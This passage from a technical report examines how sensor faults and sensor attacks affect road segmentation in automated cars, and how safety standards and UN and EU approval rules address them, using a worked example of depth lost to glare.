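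A bigger problem is that the scoring penalises a safe response. If a car detects that its LiDAR has shifted and pulls over, the run counts as a failure because the car didn't reach its destination. Tian and colleagues left the severity of the failures for later work, so we can't tell how many of the 95 were collisions.

The researchers then recreated some of the failures with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, tilted the LiDAR, or shone a powerful torch at both sensors. On average, 60% of the chosen failures recurred with the covered lens, 82% with the tilted LiDAR and 92% with the torch. Every chosen case had already failed in simulation, so these figures measure how well the simulator predicts real failures, not how often such faults cause them. The torch result is the most worrying for fusion because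 one light source degraded both sensors at once.

### From a false measurement to a crash

Attacks also have to get through the rest of the driving system before they cause harm. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack they drew a graph that leads from the manipulated sensor through errors inside the system to a physical consequence. Each arrow in the graph carries a condition, and the attack stops if the condition does not hold. Some of the main conditions are:

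- Fusion passes on a false measurement only if it outweighs the other sensors.
- The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, needs to receive the error in several frames.
- The planner may react to the error only in certain traffic situations.
- A collision or hard braking requires an error close to the car.

The main example is a LiDAR attack that creates a ghost vehicle. A ghost directly in front of the car could make it brake, but creating objects within 5 metres is difficult against modern sensors. A ghost further away is easier to create, and if it moves, the tracker follows it. The prediction module then extends its movement into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. An error that looks harmless at the sensor can therefore become dangerous in a later module.

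Something similar could happen with road masks. Suppose a planner treats a patch of ground as free if at least three of the last five masks label it as road. If an attack makes 20% of masks wrongly label the patch as road, independently of one another, the planner accepts the false road 6% of the time. At 70%, the planner accepts it 84% of the time. Combining frames makes rare errors rarer but frequent errors even more frequent, and tests on single images don't measure this effect.

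Zhang and colleagues built the graphs by hand, with two experts working separately and then resolving their disagreements. The graphs show which routes are possible but not how likely each one is. They also cover only cars with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, not cars in which one network does everything from sensing to steering.

### Where the wrong pixels are

A small loss of IoU can matter greatly or not at all, depending on where the errors are. The table compares three errors in an otherwise perfect mask, for a KITTI-sized image with 100,000 road pixels and the focal length and camera height used earlier.

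| Error | Wrong pixels | Road IoU | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane, 20 m ahead, labelled as road | 1,100 | 98.9% | The car does not brake |
| Strip 1 m deep across the lane, 20 m ahead, labelled as blocked | 350 | 99.7% | The car brakes for nothing |
| Road beyond a central barrier labelled as blocked | 10,000 | 90.0% | None |

The error with by far the largest loss of IoU is the only harmless one.

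The effect of an error also depends on how long it lasts. An error that is gone in the next frame hardly matters, but if the mask doesn't show the pedestrian until the car is 10 metres away, the car has to brake much harder, as in the earlier braking example.

A more useful score would count obstacle pixels that the system mislabels as road, but only those within the car's stopping distance and in the strip it is about to drive over. A second score would be needed for false blockages in the same strip, where the system labels clear road as an obstacle. Both scores depend on the car's speed and planned path, so a researcher can't compute them from an ordinary set of labelled images without making assumptions about the car.

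### What the safety standards cover

Car safety standards divide sensor problems mainly by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken cable, a failed memory chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily people could still avoid the harm. The ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. At level D, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is less than one in 100 million hours. The car must detect a fault and reach a safe state before the fault can cause harm, within what the standard calls the fault-tolerant time interval.

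ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers performance limits that aren't malfunctions, such as when a depth camera works as designed but can't measure through glare. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a wet road that reflects like a mirror, and check that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria they have defined. The hardest part is dealing with triggering conditions nobody has thought of, because nobody can write a specific test for them. An automated search like that of Tian and colleagues could help find some.

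ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both approaches to AI components. A road segmentation network can mislabel an unfamiliar surface even when no part is broken, and the cause may lie in its training data or design. The specification requires manufacturers to derive safety requirements for the network, show that their data suit the conditions of use, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. Sensor dropout or a mask for invalid depth could form part of that argument, but the specification requires neither.

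For deliberate attacks, ISO/SAE 21434 sets out an engineering process in which the manufacturer identifies what an attacker could harm, traces the possible attack paths, rates how feasible they are, and decides how to treat each risk. Under UN Regulation 155, manufacturers must manage cybersecurity risks to get a vehicle approved in the countries that apply the regulation, including EU members. An authority audits the manufacturer's processes for development, production and the years after sale, and also assesses the vehicle type. The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors, but most entries concern communication links, servers and software.

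Roadside attacks are hard to classify under this division. The timing attack described earlier is clearly a cybersecurity problem because it needs access to the car's internal network. But an attacker can place a mirror in front of a traffic cone without any access to the car. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, but a shop window can reflect laser pulses in the same way as an attacker's mirror. A manufacturer that addresses natural reflections would therefore also gain some protection against the mirror attack.

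UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists topics the argument must address, including sensor faults and machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for perception. Like the ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

### Approval rules in December 2026

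The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries, including Japan, the UK and the members of the EU, that recognise each other's type approvals under a UN system. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries outside that system, such as the United States and China, which have to turn it into national rules.

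Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July.

According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring once cars are in service. A June proposal to amend the draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, concerns how manufacturers describe the response to failures, such as fallback operation, redundant or different systems, or switching off automated functions. This description would be the natural place to explain what the car does if it loses its depth image.

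*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, and for automated parking. The driving system must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still drive. If it can't, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing down and stopping in the safest possible place. It must also handle every reasonably foreseeable critical scenario within its operating conditions, and the rules list low sun that dazzles cameras as one example.

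So far, manufacturers can use the EU scheme only for small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking, so that the limit can be lifted for these systems first. A valet parking system may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with obstacles in its path. In one test, it must stop for the "smallest relevant object", placed, for example, behind a curve or on a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the size of that object.

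The United States is still working on voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 and that possible topics include safety cases.

### Is there a required score for segmentation?

None of these frameworks appears to set a numerical robustness requirement for segmentation, such as a minimum IoU with a missing sensor, a maximum performance loss under noise, or a number of changed pixels that a certificate must cover.

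The frameworks set numerical requirements for hardware or for the whole vehicle. Under the EU rules of 2022, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in while the car is closing on it at 50 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if at least 1.41 seconds remain before impact. A car would fail such a test if its perception system lost track of the pedestrian or the other vehicle, regardless of the system's IoU.

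The same rules suggest an overall target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one in 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Test drives can hardly prove this figure before a car goes on sale. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death, since

$$e^{-10^{-7}\,\times\,30{,}000{,}000} = e^{-3} \approx 0.05.$$

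A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to drive the required hours. After every major software update, it would also be unclear how many of those hours still count.

### An example: depth lost to glare

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a low sun, using a colour image and stereo depth to segment the road. The sun saturates part of both camera images, so stereo matching finds no depth for the lane between 20 and 50 metres ahead. A stationary car is 50 metres ahead. Software fills the gap in the depth data with a smooth surface, the network labels that surface as road, and the planner maintains the car's speed. The hazard is a collision with the undetected stationary car at 54 km/h.

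The framework that applies depends on why the depth is missing:

| Cause | Main framework |
|---|---|
| Low sun, with every part working as designed | ISO 21448 |
| A fault in the camera's exposure control | ISO 26262 |
| A network that never learned to handle saturated images | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 21448 |
| Someone pointing a bright light at the camera | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |

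UL 4600 would cover the argument about all four causes together. The car may not be able to tell the causes apart, so it makes sense to design one response that is safe in every case.

The EU rules set a target deceleration of at most 4 m/s² for a minimal risk manoeuvre, although they allow more after a severe failure. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 28 of the 50 metres available to stop, and it covers the other 22 metres in 1.46 seconds. If 0.3 seconds pass between the alarm and the start of braking, the car has about 1.16 seconds to detect the loss of depth. If detection takes 2 seconds, the car has to brake at 7.3 m/s², but the collision formula in the EU rules uses a maximum of 6 m/s² for most automated vehicles.

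The detector should also measure missing depth along the planned path, before any interpolation. On a KITTI image, a lane 3.5 metres wide covers only about 3,200 pixels between 20 and 50 metres, or 0.7% of the image. The indoor robot described earlier slowed down when more than 40% of its depth image was unreliable, and a rule like that would miss a loss of depth across that stretch of lane. MMCert's guarantee wouldn't help either, because the missing area is about ten times its limit for depth pixels.

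Switching to a colour-only network is the obvious fallback for a dead depth sensor, but here the same glare has damaged the colour image. LiDAR may not solve the problem either, given what strong light did to Apollo. Radar would be a better backup because sunlight does not affect it. Without a reliable second source, the planner should treat the gap as unknown rather than free, and drive slowly enough to stop before it. If depth is valid up to 20 metres, the highest suitable speed $v$ solves

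$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} = 20,$$

which gives 11.5 m/s, or 41 km/h. A moderate reduction in speed may therefore be enough once the car has passed the obstacle or established that the road is clear. If the glare spreads to the area directly ahead, or the car was not designed for such light, it needs to stop. Under the EU rules, it may then set off again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone.

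Stopping too readily is dangerous in its own way, as the rear-end collisions after needless braking showed. A safety case would have to address both errors, with evidence such as:

- records of how often low sun removes depth from the lane, by route, season and time of day
- the share of such events that the detector catches within 1.16 seconds
- the share of obstacle pixels in the lane that the network labels as road when depth is missing, measured with the car's own software and settings
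- paired runs of the whole car with and without glare, followed by track tests in real low sun, with safe stops counted separately from collisions
- the number of false alarms per hour and how the car behaves after them
- a plan for monitoring glare events in service, with a limit at which the manufacturer has to act

Liao and colleagues' zeroing tests would support the third item only weakly, because a saturated image is not all zeros and they did not test the networks used in the car.

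Such evidence lets a manufacturer derive its own numerical requirement. Suppose glare removes depth from the lane once in 100 hours, an obstacle stands in the gap in one of 10,000 such events, and the detector misses 1% of them. The rate of undetected hazards is then

$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}.$$

That rate is a tenth of the EU's indicative figure, even if every such event were fatal. Without the detector, it would be ten times the EU figure. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 1% of glare events, the manufacturer would need about 300 independent events without a miss, which is feasible.

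The figure for obstacles is harder to defend. Glare and obstacles may coincide much more often than their average rates would imply, because in winter the sun is low during rush hour, when stationary traffic is common. The overall target also has to cover all other hazards, so allotting a tenth of it to glare alone is generous.

### Should authorities approve a process?

The new UN rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley also emphasises this approach in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasting the safety case with a single performance measure.

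This approach is reasonable because no list of tests can include every combination of light, weather, traffic and sensor fault, and a manufacturer could tune its system to a published list. A sensible limit also depends on a car's speed, sensors and fallback, as the glare example shows, so a single IoU threshold for every car would be arbitrary. Audits can also cover software updates and worn sensors, which a test before sale can't. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, argues in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that a common framework gives manufacturers certainty and consumers confidence.

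The main objection is that the manufacturer selects the scenarios, defines the acceptance criteria and produces most of the evidence that the authority judges. A company can follow a careful process and still never test how its system handles a frozen depth image. In the experiments described earlier, networks with nearly equal scores on clean images differed by tens of points after losing a sensor. An authority could not have learned this from documents about the development process unless someone had run the test.

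Regulators have also found weaknesses. A UK paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation 185 with no specific provision for assessing them. A Japanese paper raises concerns about systems in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. Such a system may have no road mask to inspect. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomes the rules but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

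Monitoring after sale can correct some of these mistakes. A European Commission paper tested warning signs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and found that these signs separated crashes from normal driving fairly well. But a car can record its distance only to obstacles it detects. If its mask labels a pedestrian as road and the pedestrian jumps aside, the log may show an uneventful drive. Finding such cases requires a second sensor that the mask does not depend on, or people to review the recordings.

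The EU rules combine process-based approval with compulsory tests. The authority must check the manufacturer's safety argument through spot checks and tests, and may test any performance requirement itself. For cars that rely on fused sensors, a short list of mandatory fault injections would close much of the remaining gap. The list could include a blank, frozen or delayed depth image, a slightly rotated sensor, and glare on both inputs. The pass mark should apply to the car's behaviour, such as stopping in time without braking needlessly, so that manufacturers remain free to choose their sensors and networks.
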